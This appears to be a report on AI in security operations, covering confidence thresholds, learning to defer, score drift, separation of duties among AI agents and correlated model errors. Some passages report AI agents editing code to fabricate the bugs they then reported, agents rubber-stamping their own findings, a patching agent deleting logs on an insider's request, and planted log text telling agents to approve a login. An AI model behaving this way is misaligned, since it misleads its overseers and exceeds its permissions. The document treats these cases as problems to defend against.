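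The more realistic test used 125 tasks in which the models had to fix a known vulnerability in an existing project. Siddiq and colleagues measured "False Trust", the share of all outputs that failed the tests despite a confidence of at least 80%. It rose from 17% on the self-contained tasks to 83% on these patches for GPT-4o-mini, and from about 9% to between 70% and 74% for the other two models. An approval rule that accepted patches with high stated confidence would have been almost useless.

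Agreement between runs has also proved a poor guide for alerts. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, had GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of which belonged to the attack. They tried five common ways of organising the model's reasoning. With the best, a single pass with a few searches, the model dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. With a majority vote over three runs, it dismissed 54.2% and used more than five times as many tokens.

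Voting only helps if the runs make different mistakes, and these runs shared a weakness. When a search for surrounding activity returned nothing, the model tended to treat that as evidence of safety. Single runs of the method used in the vote dismissed 98.6% of attacks when no search returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in general question answering. For some models, measures of how much the answers varied were an unreliable basis for deciding when the model should decline to answer. Results generally improved when the researchers added a separate signal trained to predict whether an answer was correct.

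Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that closes an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing it. Missed attacks fell to 3.1%, while the share of alerts sent to analysts rose from between 8.5% and 14.0% to 18.4%. The system also divided the work among several agents, so the stricter rule for dismissal may not explain the whole drop in missed attacks. Its agents report confidence scores, but the final decision does not use them as a cutoff. In one case the investigating agent reported 95% confidence that seven mailbox logins in three minutes were an attack, but they were harmless and looked like a mail program reconnecting.

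Newer models triage alerts much better than older ones. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 97% and 98% of alerts correctly on two datasets and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 89% and 96%, while GPT-4o-mini classified only 51% and 75% correctly. Current models are stronger still, so the miss rates for GPT-4.1 are weak evidence of what they would miss. But these figures measure only accuracy, and a more accurate model can still be overconfident about the alerts it gets wrong. The test was also small. GPT-5 made no mistakes on 80 harmless alerts, and its true false-positive rate could still be almost 4%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are.

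### Why most alerts can be false even when detection is good

Suppose a system screens 100,000 events, ten of which are real attacks. If it detects 99% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%, it will on average catch 9.9 attacks and flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless events. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is therefore about 1% of roughly 1,010 alerts.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of an attack before the alert by the strength of the evidence. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. An alert is 99 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless event (99% divided by 1%), so the odds afterwards are about 1 to 101. The alert is strong evidence, but attacks are so rare that it is still far more likely to be a false alarm.

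For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, point out that even a rate of 0.1% produces a thousand false alerts on a day with a million events. Mohsin and colleagues cite studies in which up to 99% of a SOC's alerts were false positives, which doesn't necessarily mean the detectors were bad.

For the same reason, a score calibrated on a benchmark can be badly wrong in a SOC. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) tests a method for detecting malware in snapshots of a computer's memory. In the test collection, where 61% of snapshots contained malware, 69% of the method's malware verdicts were correct. If only 1% of snapshots contained malware and the error rates stayed the same, 1.4% of those verdicts would be correct by the paper's calculation, or 70 false alarms for every true one. The same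 problem applies to a triage model like GPT-5. If 1% of the alerts it saw were real and its false-positive rate were 4%, it would escalate about four harmless alerts for each attack.

Rare attacks also flatter a system that dismisses too much. One that dismissed all 100,000 events would be right 99.99% of the time.

### Deriving the three bands

The right thresholds come from comparing the expected loss from each choice. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, W the loss from acting wrongly, for example by isolating a healthy machine, and M the loss from missing a real attack. A review adds a loss r, and if the threat is real, waiting for the review adds further damage d. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right and that prompt action stops a real attack completely.

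| Choice | When it costs something | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | The threat is false | (1 − p)W |
| Ask a person | Always r, plus d if the threat is real | r + pd |
| Dismiss | The threat is real | pM |

Acting is cheaper than asking when (1 − p)W < r + pd. Rearranging gives W − r < p(W + d), so the system should act alone when

p > (W − r)/(W + d)

Dismissing is cheaper than asking when pM < r + pd, so the system should dismiss when

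p < r/(M − d)

Between the two thresholds, the AI should ask for a review. The second formula assumes that M is larger than d. If waiting for a review did as much damage as missing the attack, there would be no point in asking.

Wrongly isolating an ordinary workstation might cost $200 in lost work, while missing an attack costs $20,000 and a review costs $50. If waiting for the review does no extra damage, the system should isolate the workstation when the probability of an attack is above (200 − 50)/200 = 75%, dismiss the alert when it is below 50/20,000 = 0.25%, and ask for a review in between.

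For a payment server, a wrong shutdown might cost $100,000, a missed attack $200,000 and a review by a more senior person $150. If waiting does no damage, the system should act alone only when its confidence that the attack is real is above 99,850/100,000, or 99.85%. If an attacker would do $50,000 of damage during the wait, the threshold falls to 99,850/150,000, or about 67%.

| Case | Dismiss below | Act above |
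|---|---|---|
| Workstation, d = $0 | 0.25% | 75% |
| Payment server, d = $0 | 0.075% | 99.85% |
| Payment server, d = $50,000 | 0.1% | 67% |

Suppose the probability of an attack on the payment server is 80%. Acting has an expected cost of $20,000 because there is a 20% chance that the shutdown is needless. Asking has an expected cost of $150 if an attacker would do no damage during the wait, but $40,150 if an attacker would do $50,000 of damage.

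The case for acting alone on an important server depends almost entirely on d, which an organisation can reduce by answering faster. If the $50,000 is the damage from an hour's delay and builds up evenly, an on-call engineer who responds in six minutes reduces d to $5,000 and raises the confidence needed to act alone to about 95%. An organisation that caps autonomy by impact would require approval for the shutdown regardless of the formula's result.

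The dismissal thresholds are far lower than people might expect. If a system is 90% confident that a workstation alert is harmless, the remaining 10% chance of an attack is still 40 times the threshold for dismissal. A single rule such as "proceed if confidence is above 90%", applied to both actions and dismissals, would close many alerts that should be reviewed.

The thresholds also show when calibration is worth paying for. In the earlier example, alerts scored at about 95% were correct only 70% of the time. Acting on such an alert on the workstation has an expected cost of $60, only $10 more than a review. On the payment server, if waiting causes no damage, acting has an expected cost of $30,000, compared with $150 for a review.

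*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) derives a simpler threshold for a system that can only escalate or close an alert. The system should escalate when p is at least C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of a missed attack. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The formula above would give 10% for the same ratio because it includes the cost of the review even when the alert proves real.

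They compared this rule with fixed cutoffs on a public dataset of network traffic. With one of their two classifiers, a random forest, a cutoff of 50% on the raw scores missed 27,400 attacks. Recalibrating the scores and escalating above 9.1% reduced that to 77, but raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. With each missed attack counted as ten false alarms, the weighted total of errors fell by 93%. The improvement was smaller with the other classifier.

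The comparison changed the calibration and the threshold together, so their separate effects are unknown. The design also included a safety rule that escalated uncertain alerts (45% to 55%) even if they fell below the threshold, but it had no effect because all such alerts were already above the 9.1% threshold. The analysts were simulated and assumed to follow the cutoffs exactly. The experiment is good evidence that a 50% cutoff is a poor choice when misses are much worse than false alarms, but weaker evidence of how much a real SOC would benefit.

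The inputs to the formulas are estimates too. The estimated harm from a miss often depends on a severity rating, and AI ratings have tended to be higher than maintainers'. Reviewers also make mistakes, so asking is less valuable than the formulas imply.

A review costs more when the team is busy, because other alerts wait while an analyst handles one. If that raises r for a workstation from $50 to $150, the system should act above 25% and dismiss below 0.75%. The range in which it asks an analyst narrows at both ends. A team can use this to match the number of questions to its staff, but it should record that the system now isolates machines on weaker evidence because analysts are overloaded, not because the AI has improved.

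### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold treats all cases with the same score alike, even though a person may be much better than the model at judging some of them and no better at judging others. For example, an analyst who knows that the finance team is travelling can immediately resolve a suspicious foreign login, but may be as unsure as the model about an encrypted file that neither can read.

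Learning to defer trains a model to choose which cases go to people. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) describe the aim as passing on a decision when a person is more likely than the classifier to get it right. They criticise earlier research for neglecting the costs of different errors. Learning to defer extends an older approach in which a classifier may decline to answer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces that older approach back to 1957.

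*When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) describes two ways a classifier can learn to decline a case. One is to add a reject class, so that "don't decide" becomes a possible label. The other is to add an abstention head, a separate output trained to spot cases the model is likely to get wrong. Rathnasuriya and Yang favour sending declined cases to other software first, such as a program analyser, which would save people's time. In their early tests, no existing uncertainty measure worked well across all tasks.

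*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of deciding when to send an alert to an analyst in simulated SOC work. Four classifiers sorted alerts into five severity levels. The baseline system accepted a rating if at least three of the four agreed, a fixed threshold of 75%, and otherwise sent the alert to an analyst. In the new system, another model decided whether to accept the rating or defer to the analyst, and learned from the analyst's corrections. The simulation covered 12 weeks at about 400 alerts an hour, with one analyst who had 48 minutes an hour for reviews and needed 4.5 minutes for a critical alert.

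On the first dataset, the share of critical alerts rated correctly rose from 86.4% under the fixed threshold to 97.7%. Alerts sent to the analyst fell from 16 to 10 an hour as the model learned.

On the second dataset, accuracy on critical alerts appeared to rise from 60% to 100%. But the new system processed only 63% of the critical alerts before the analyst's time ran out. The rest kept the classifiers' original ratings, which were right 62% of the time. Accuracy over all critical alerts was therefore about 86%, still far better than the baseline. The new system also produced 992 false positives in the paper's comparison, against 48 for the fixed threshold, because it used the analyst's time on severe alerts and left more harmless ones uncorrected.

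The experiment simulated the analyst using the dataset's own correct labels, so every deferred alert came back with the right rating and the model learned from perfect corrections. Real analysts tire and disagree with one another, and a model trained on their verdicts would learn some of their errors. The new system also sorted alerts by severity before choosing which to defer, so part of the gain may come from putting the worst alerts first, which a SOC could do without any learning. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge the problem with simulated feedback and explain that training needs so many interactions that it would occupy real analysts for weeks.

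### Drift, missing verdicts and attackers

A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the match between scores and outcomes, and that match changes. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2025) gives the example of a legitimate software rollout that makes many computers run PowerShell, a scripting tool that attackers also use. The detector's scores then rise sharply for all of them at once. If the detector were allowed to isolate any machine scoring above 75%, it could disconnect much of the company.

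Ndichu and colleagues propose monitoring the scores for such shifts. Their system compares the average scores of older and more recent alerts. When the two differ enough, it sends analysts a small batch to label, half of them close to the threshold and half with the highest scores. It updates the model only after it has at least 32 labels, because updating on a few cases can make calibration worse.

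On two public datasets, this cut false alarms per million harmless events by 43% and 21% compared with a model that never changed, but lowered recall by about ten percentage points. A simpler alternative, which kept the model frozen and adjusted only the threshold, had even fewer false alarms, but its recall fell by 55 percentage points on one dataset, which has 28 quiet days followed by a 47-minute burst of attacks. During a quiet month, a team can see how many false alarms a higher threshold would remove, but not how many attacks it would miss.

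A shift in scores is also an imperfect warning. A harmless change, such as the software rollout, can cause one, and a new kind of attack may not shift the scores at all if it looks like normal activity.

A team that recalibrates only on alerts its analysts opened learns nothing about low-scoring alerts, where the missed attacks are. Ndichu and colleagues' system has the same gap because it mostly requests labels near or above the threshold. Analysts can close the gap by investigating a random sample of dismissed alerts, but this is expensive. To be 95% sure that fewer than 0.25% of dismissed workstation alerts are attacks, they would have to check about 1,200 and find none. At $50 per alert, that costs $60,000, as much as three missed attacks.

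High confidence thresholds are hard to verify. Eleven correct isolations in a row are enough to be 95% sure that a workstation detector is right more than 75% of the time. Showing with the same certainty that a detector is right more than 99.85% of the time takes about 2,000 correct cases in a row, and no company has 2,000 attacks on its payment server to learn from. In practice, a threshold of 99.85% means that a person should always decide.

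Serious attacks often have the fewest examples. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, nearly all of the attack alerts came from noisy scanning of websites, which their improved system caught almost every time. It missed all three alerts from a scan of network services and one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. Five cases are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the 3.1% overall miss rate doesn't show that the system catches these attacks reliably. *When Benign Is Unverified* reports the same difficulty and makes no claim about whether its scores are calibrated, because only eight of its 43 memory snapshots were available for checking calibration.

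Attackers can also manipulate confidence scores. Chowdhury and Tanvir list tampering with logs, flooding analysts with alerts until they stop looking, and staging harmless outcomes so that the model learns from false labels. For example, an intruder could trigger the same odd but harmless login every day until the model learns from analysts' labels that it is safe, then use that kind of login in an attack. Altered input text can also shift a language model's stated confidence. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that methods with better calibration were no less vulnerable to this. A calibration test on ordinary alerts therefore doesn't show how the scores behave under attack. Evidence that the attacker can't edit, such as logs from a separate system, is safer grounds for closing an alert than a high confidence score.

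### Confidence in a flaw and confidence in its fix

A score of 98% on a finding means at most that the flaw is probably real. It is not evidence that the proposed patch removes the flaw or leaves the rest of the program working. If the flaw is real with probability 98% and the patch is sound with probability 80%, deploying the patch fixes a real flaw without breaking the program at most 80% of the time. When a product shows one confidence figure beside both the finding and the patch, people may mistake confidence in the finding for confidence in the patch.

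The results on repository patches show that knowing a flaw exists does not ensure a working fix. The prompt described a known vulnerability to the models, but most of their patches still failed. Siddiq and colleagues also tried using low confidence to select code for automatic repair. Security improved only a little, and the repairs often broke working code.

A patch therefore has to be checked against the thresholds separately. For this check, p is the probability that the patch is sound, W is the harm from the outage or new vulnerability that a bad patch would cause, and d is the damage an attacker could do through the open flaw while somebody reviews the patch. The estimate of p has to rest on evidence about the patch itself, such as whether the original exploit now fails, whether the program's tests pass, and how often earlier patches of the same kind had to be rolled back.

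## Separating detection from approval

If one AI system finds a flaw, writes the patch and then judges the patch, a single misreading can go uncaught through all three steps. A model that misunderstands how a program checks passwords may report a flaw that isn't there, rewrite code that worked, and add a test that the new code passes. Organisations have long guarded against this kind of failure through separation of duties, under which no single person or system can complete a sensitive task alone. This depends on the second person judging independently, which is doubtful when the second person is replaced by a copy of the first system.

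### From two keys to two people

Saltzer and Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. If different programs, organisations or people hold the keys, a single accident, deception or breach of trust isn't enough to open the lock. They also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user has only the permissions its job requires.

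In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson based a model of data integrity on a similar accounting practice. When a company buys something, one person authorises the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises payment, so a clerk who wants to pay an invented supplier needs accomplices. Clark and Wilson's basic rule was that whoever creates or certifies a procedure for changing data may not run it on the real data. Under this rule, whoever writes a software patch may not deploy it.

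A looser version applies the rule to each item instead of each job. A clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may never pay a voucher they prepared. This works because the second clerk is a different person, whereas two instances of one AI model could divide the work in the same way and still have all the same weaknesses.

NIST, the US national standards agency, catalogues the government's current controls in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Control AC-5, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, requires an organisation to document the duties it separates and define access permissions that support the separation. The discussion in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* adds that people who administer access should not also administer audits.

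Saltzer and Schroeder let programs hold a key, but dual authorisation is stricter and requires individuals. Control AC-3(2), reproduced in G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*, allows chosen commands to run only after two authorised individuals approve them. Control CM-5(4) applies the same rule to system changes. According to myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, the two people need enough skill to tell whether a change is correct, and both are accountable for it. A team that requires dual authorisation for firewall changes therefore can't count an AI's recommendation as one of the two approvals.

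NIST may eventually say more about agents. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed versions of NIST's controls tailored to single-agent and multi-agent systems.

### Five roles for one vulnerability

The work of fixing a vulnerability divides naturally into five roles. The table below is one way to apply the older rules to them.

| Role | Receives | May write | Must lack |
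|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | A read-only copy of the code and a sandbox | Candidate findings, each with a test that demonstrates the flaw | Credentials to change the original code, confirm findings or reach production |
| Validator | The finding, its test and an untouched copy of the code | A verdict on that finding | Credentials to file findings or edit the finder's evidence |
| Fix author | A confirmed finding and a working copy of the code | A proposed patch on a separate branch | Credentials to merge the patch or change the tests that will judge it |
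| Approver | The patch, the test results and the validator's verdict | An approval or refusal of that exact version | Credentials to change the patch or deploy it |
| Executor | One approved version | The deployment of that version | Credentials to edit code, issue approvals or erase logs |

The approver is a person, and AI can fill the first three roles. The executor can be ordinary software, since installing an approved version shouldn't require judgement.

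Some of the restrictions are necessary even though they look fussy. A validator that could file findings would become a second finder whose claims nobody checks. An approver who improves a patch during review becomes one of its authors, so somebody else should approve the result. The executor has to check the approval at deployment, because otherwise the fix author could change the patch after the approver had read it.

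Handling a security alert can be split into separate roles. One tool reports a suspicious login, a second looks for evidence of a harmless cause, and a third proposes isolating the laptop. If an analyst approves, a program with permission to isolate machines carries out the order. The second tool should use logs that the first cannot alter, and the third should have no credentials for the isolation system.

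### Why a prompt is a weak boundary

Creating these roles only by telling each agent what it may do is risky, because the agent's permissions may allow more. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with partner agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, gives an example in which an agent that installs patches has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs.

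An instruction never to delete logs might have stopped this, but only if the model followed it. The model receives that instruction in the same context as the insider's message and any hostile text in the files it reads. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete logs, no message can make the agent delete them unless the permission system itself has a flaw.

A model can also break a boundary without any attacker. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that edited a program's source code to make their exploits work, then reported the bugs they had created. Cloudflare now runs every test against the original code. Agents can still edit their own copies, but those edits no longer count as evidence.

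To enforce such boundaries, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys, and denying agents access to their own privileges and logs. If a finder and an executor share one service account, the deployment system cannot tell their requests apart, even if their prompts assign them different roles. *AI Finds the Holes*, from the engineering newsletter Tech Trenches, takes a similar approach with databases, giving a model that queries one a separate, read-only credential so that any unexpected attempt to write fails.

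Narrow permissions create work. Cloudflare's agents can record a request for a tool or environment they lack, and the system reruns the task once a person supplies it. Agents had recorded such requests 25,472 times across 128 code repositories, although software can handle some of them by rebuilding the agent's container. The alternative is to grant agents broad access at the start and trust them not to misuse it.

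### One model hunting, another judging

Cloudflare's harness, the software that coordinates its agents, separates most of these roles. First, agents map a program and decide where an attacker might reach it. "Hunter" agents then look for particular kinds of flaw. Before filing a finding, a hunter must state who the attacker is and which security boundary the attack would cross. This removes findings that give an attacker no new access, such as a report that someone with write access to a database can change its contents.

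Ordinary code then checks that the cited files exist and that the proposed patch and test are readable as code. If both checks pass, a separate validator agent, which can't file findings of its own, tries to disprove the finding. Cloudflare says a hunter allowed to review its own findings will confidently validate all of them, but it doesn't report how often this happened.

The remaining findings move to a second system, which runs on a different model. It merges duplicates and checks whether the flaw still exists and whether an attacker could reach it in production. Its "Fixer" agent then adapts the proposed patch and runs the relevant test, which should fail on the old code and pass on the new. The Fixer never merges code, and a person has to review the branch before it is merged.

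About 12,057 of the 20,799 raw candidates (58%) passed validation, and findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. The second system set aside 5,442 as duplicates and 1,154 as misdirected or low risk, which left 7,245 for engineering teams. These figures cover only the automated stages, so they don't measure how many findings the engineers would accept.

Cloudflare also reports that the share of candidates rejected at validation fell from 40% to 11%, and attributes the drop to better background information for the hunters. That is plausible, but the rate would also fall if the validator had started accepting more false findings. A team could test for this by planting known false findings and counting how many the validator rejects.

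The roles are also only partly separate. Cloudflare uses one model throughout the discovery system, so the agent that first tries to disprove a finding runs on the same model as the hunter. A different model comes in only afterwards, and it both judges the finding and prepares the fix. The Fixer also rewrites the hunter's tests to match the project's style, and an error in that rewriting could make a bad patch pass. Keeping the original test and rerunning it outside the Fixer's control would guard against this with little extra work.

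Cloudflare's newer service for customers relies more openly on a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber does the mapping, hunting and validation, according to Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*. Most of the independent checking happens outside the model: separate software checks each proposal, Cloudflare's staff validate it, and the customer decides whether to use the patch. The model cannot apply anything it proposes. The one shortcut is for temporary firewall rules that reduce exposure while engineers review a patch. Cloudflare deploys these rules itself if the customer has authorised the service to defend its site.

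### Engineers between the model and the maintainers

In June 2026 OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started a programme in which people validate what AI models find. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits engineers consulted the maintainers of open-source projects, including curl and Python, then used OpenAI's models to look for flaws in them. In one pipeline, a candidate flaw had to pass a first screening, two checks for false positives, a search for duplicates and a final gate before an engineer tried to confirm it.

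Engineers then reviewed every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it. They reproduced the evidence, compared the finding with the project's own documentation, reassessed its severity and removed duplicates. They also wrote and submitted patches, but the maintainers decided which ones to deploy. The same engineer could therefore validate a finding and write the fix, but the person who approved it belonged to a different organisation and knew the code better.

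Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the team submitted 64 proposed code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week. Maintainers had already merged 37 of the changes, which suggests they found the work useful, though many of the changes added tests or features instead of fixing vulnerabilities. Many of the other 27 were still under review. Neither company reports how many candidates the engineers threw out, so it is hard to estimate how much their review improved on the judging agents alone.

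The most useful lesson may be that a validator needs the project's own security documentation. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical without explicit guidance. Generic tools for filtering false positives helped only to a point, while one cryptography project's security documentation reduced them dramatically. A validator that reads the project's threat model has information the finder may not have had, which gives it much more to go on than the finder's report and the same code alone.

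### Is a second AI a second opinion?

A validator is useful to the extent that it catches the finder's mistakes. The chance that a false finding gets past both is

P(both wrong) = P(finder wrong) × P(validator wrong, given that the finder is wrong)

If the two models make unrelated mistakes, the last term is the validator's ordinary error rate. But the validator checks only claims that the other model has already got wrong, and these may be the claims it is most likely to get wrong too.

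Suppose a finder reports 1,000 flaws, of which 300 are false, and the validator correctly confirms all 700 real ones. In tests on randomly chosen false claims, the validator confirms 10%. If that rate held here, 30 false findings would get through and precision would be 96%. If the validator shares many of the finder's weaknesses and confirms 40% of the false claims, 120 get through and precision falls to 85%. An organisation that had tested the validator only on random claims would still expect 96%.

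*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to benchmark questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. Two related Llama models did so on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.87% for a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. Buying models from two vendors therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

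The study also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. The errors that remain are therefore harder to catch by asking another good model, though this doesn't make better models worse validators, because they also make fewer errors in total.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice problems, and all 37 failed the same 160. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, the most popular wrong answer to one of these questions would have drawn about 23% of the models. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on each of six others. A few of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, since good models would then also agree on a "wrong" answer. In the other cases, a vote among the models would have given no warning of a problem.

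The overlap varies greatly from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures it by comparing repeated answers from two models:

shared-error rate = pairings where both give the same wrong answer / pairings where at least one is wrong

For four pairs of models on a set of hard science questions, when at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair. So the choice of validator matters a great deal, and a team can measure this rate for its own pair by running both models on past findings it already knows to be true or false.

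These tests all have models answer questions, but a security validator can also run the exploit. If the exploit crashes the unmodified code, the crash is evidence even if the validator and the finder are the same model. Their shared weaknesses matter most for questions that running code does little to answer, such as whether the supposed attacker could realistically exist or whether the project promises to protect against the attack.

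Cloudflare calls its second model an unbiased third party, which is too strong a claim given these results. Cloudflare has observed that different models find different bugs in the same code, which is a good reason to search with several models. But models that miss different bugs may still classify the same false claims as true.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 did worse with a majority vote than with a single pass. In Siddiq and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini was confident in most of its failed patches. Both models are old, and newer ones probably judge their own work better, but any misunderstanding that led to a mistake would still affect the model's check of its work.

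One reason to separate detection from approval is that a model's own verdicts can't show how well it filters out false positives. Tech Trenches makes a weaker argument, that a system able to clear its own false positives at scale wouldn't produce so many in the first place. A model can produce many raw false positives and still filter them well. Cloudflare deliberately tunes its hunters to over-report, because small flaws can combine into a serious attack, and filters the results afterwards.

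### Patches that pass their tests

A test that demonstrates a flaw is a natural way to check the fix, but it triggers the flaw in only one way. For example, a program might reserve 256 bytes for a name and crash when someone sends 5,000. A patch that rejects names longer than 4,000 bytes would pass the test, but an attacker could still overflow the reserved space by sending 1,000.

When a check runs can matter as much as what it checks. Trail of Bits reported several flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, including size limits that the library applied only after storing the attacker's data. A test of whether the server rejects oversized requests would pass, because the server does reject them, but only after they have used up the memory the limit was meant to protect.

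Cloudflare warns that a model left to patch freely will fix a security bug while quietly breaking an unrelated feature or adding new bugs. Cloudflare's Fixer normally runs only the test for the affected code, and runs the full test suite when it can't select that test alone. Running one test saves time but can't reveal a broken feature elsewhere, so the full suite still has to run before anyone merges the patch.

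The bad patches that Siddiq and colleagues counted failed their tests, but other faults appear only after deployment. Tech Trenches cites a survey by Lightrun, a vendor of debugging tools, in which 200 engineering leaders reported that 43% of AI-generated code changes needed manual debugging in production after passing earlier tests. The figure covers AI code in general and comes from a company that benefits from the problem, so it is a poor estimate of how often security patches fail. But it suggests that code that passes its tests often still doesn't work in production.

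Separation helps here if it extends to the tests. The validator can write several variants of the exploit and keep them from the fix author until the patch is finished. In the example above, names of 257, 1,000 and 5,000 bytes would expose the bad patch. A fix author that has seen only the 5,000-byte version cannot tailor the patch to the others. Somebody also has to check ordinary behaviour, for instance by sending the same legitimate requests to the old and new versions and comparing the replies.

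### When several agents approve

The Five Eyes guidance proposes separating roles among agents as well as between agents and people. It recommends roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries and delegations that expire. It doesn't describe the three roles in detail, but the names suggest that one agent plans and assigns work, one gathers information and one makes changes. None of the three is an approver. In the scheme above, finders and validators would be readers with permission to record their conclusions, and the executor would be an actuator. A fix author falls between reader and actuator because it writes code, but only on a branch.

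The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. For example, quarantining one suspicious email might need two agents to agree, while shutting down a payment server would also need an authorised person's approval. The same document advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so the high-stakes rule is best read as a safeguard for organisations that use them for riskier or more sensitive ones.

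The moderate-stakes rule depends on the agents' independence. Three copies of one model with the same prompt and evidence provide something closer to one opinion than three. To find vulnerabilities, Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions and a shared forum, had them review one another's findings, and used a separate arbiter agent to decide which findings were new and valid. A separate arbiter is better than letting the group approve its own work, but the forum lets one agent's mistaken explanation influence the reviewers before they have looked at the code.

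An attacker can also exploit shared evidence by planting a log entry containing instructions to treat a login as approved, which exposes every agent that reads the entry to those instructions. The agencies warn that a compromised agent can spread false information to others that trust it. For moderate stakes, a sensible version of their rule would require two models with low measured overlap and at least one source of evidence that the attacker can't write to. A deterministic check, such as whether the machine is on a list of critical servers, can often help more than a third agent's vote.

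### Delay and the named approver

Every handoff takes time that an attacker may use. In discussing dual authorisation, NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when they need an immediate response. For patches, though, the automated part of the separation adds little delay. In a benchmark that Cloudflare describes as realistic, scanning a program of about 30,000 lines takes three to four hours. Removing duplicates and judging the findings takes another three hours, and preparing fixes for 80 bugs takes about five minutes per bug. The most urgent ten or so fixes reach production in five days. Dropping the second model's review would save at most three hours.

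Human review and staged release account for most of those five days, and Cloudflare doesn't say how the time divides between them. People can be much faster when they know the code. Trail of Bits reported eight issues to the aiohttp maintainers, who wrote and merged fixes for all of them within hours, seven in one five-hour window. The handoff from the outside team that found and checked the flaws evidently didn't delay the fixes.

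Containing an attack leaves less time for approval, so approval may have to come in advance, as Ghanem proposes. Approval is still separate from detection, because the detecting agent can't widen its own authority.

Assigning responsibility is harder. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of several agents that approve payments or update records and produce a wrong result. Investigators struggle to tell which agent caused the error because the decision is spread across planning, retrieval and execution agents. The same could happen with a bad patch, because each step would look reasonable given the one before it. The finder might describe the flaw badly, the validator might miss the mistake, the fix author might follow the description, and the approver might rely on the validator.

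The usual reply is that one named approver owns the decision to deploy, however many agents contributed. Tech Trenches similarly says that findings need a name attached. Ownership makes one person accountable for an outage and gives that person a reason to refuse a patch backed by weak evidence. It is also compatible with a dual-authorisation rule if the second approver checks the change independently and one of the two still has the final decision.

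Naming an approver doesn't ensure a good review. An approver who has thirty seconds per patch, or who can't read the programming language, is mostly there to take the blame. The approver needs the validator's evidence, the tests that the fix author never saw, and the authority to say no without justifying the delay. If the organisation can't provide these, responsibility should rest with the manager who set up the process.

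## How many findings and actions people can supervise

An approver can read each patch properly only if there aren't too many. Suppose an organisation's AI escalates 400 cases a day and each takes a reviewer 12 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 80 hours. Eight reviewers with six usable hours each have 48 hours, enough for 240 cases, so the backlog grows by 160 cases a day.

Leaving those cases unreviewed has a similar effect to deciding to ignore them. If the team works through cases in order, one that arrives on the eleventh day will wait about a week. Where unanswered requests expire after seven days, as they do in Microsoft's tool, requests would then start to expire before anyone opened them. To keep up, the organisation could hire six more reviewers, cut the average review to 7.2 minutes or send people fewer cases.

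### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

With six more reviewers, the team would have 84 hours for 80 hours of work. Its members would be busy 95% of the time, which would leave them little time to catch up if they fell behind one morning.

The standard model of a queue with one server shows how quickly waits grow. It assumes that cases arrive at random, that review times vary widely around an average (following an exponential distribution), and that one reviewer takes the cases in order. If ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the work fills, then

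average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average review time

| Reviewer's time in use | Average wait, in reviews | Average wait, at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 3 hours 48 minutes |
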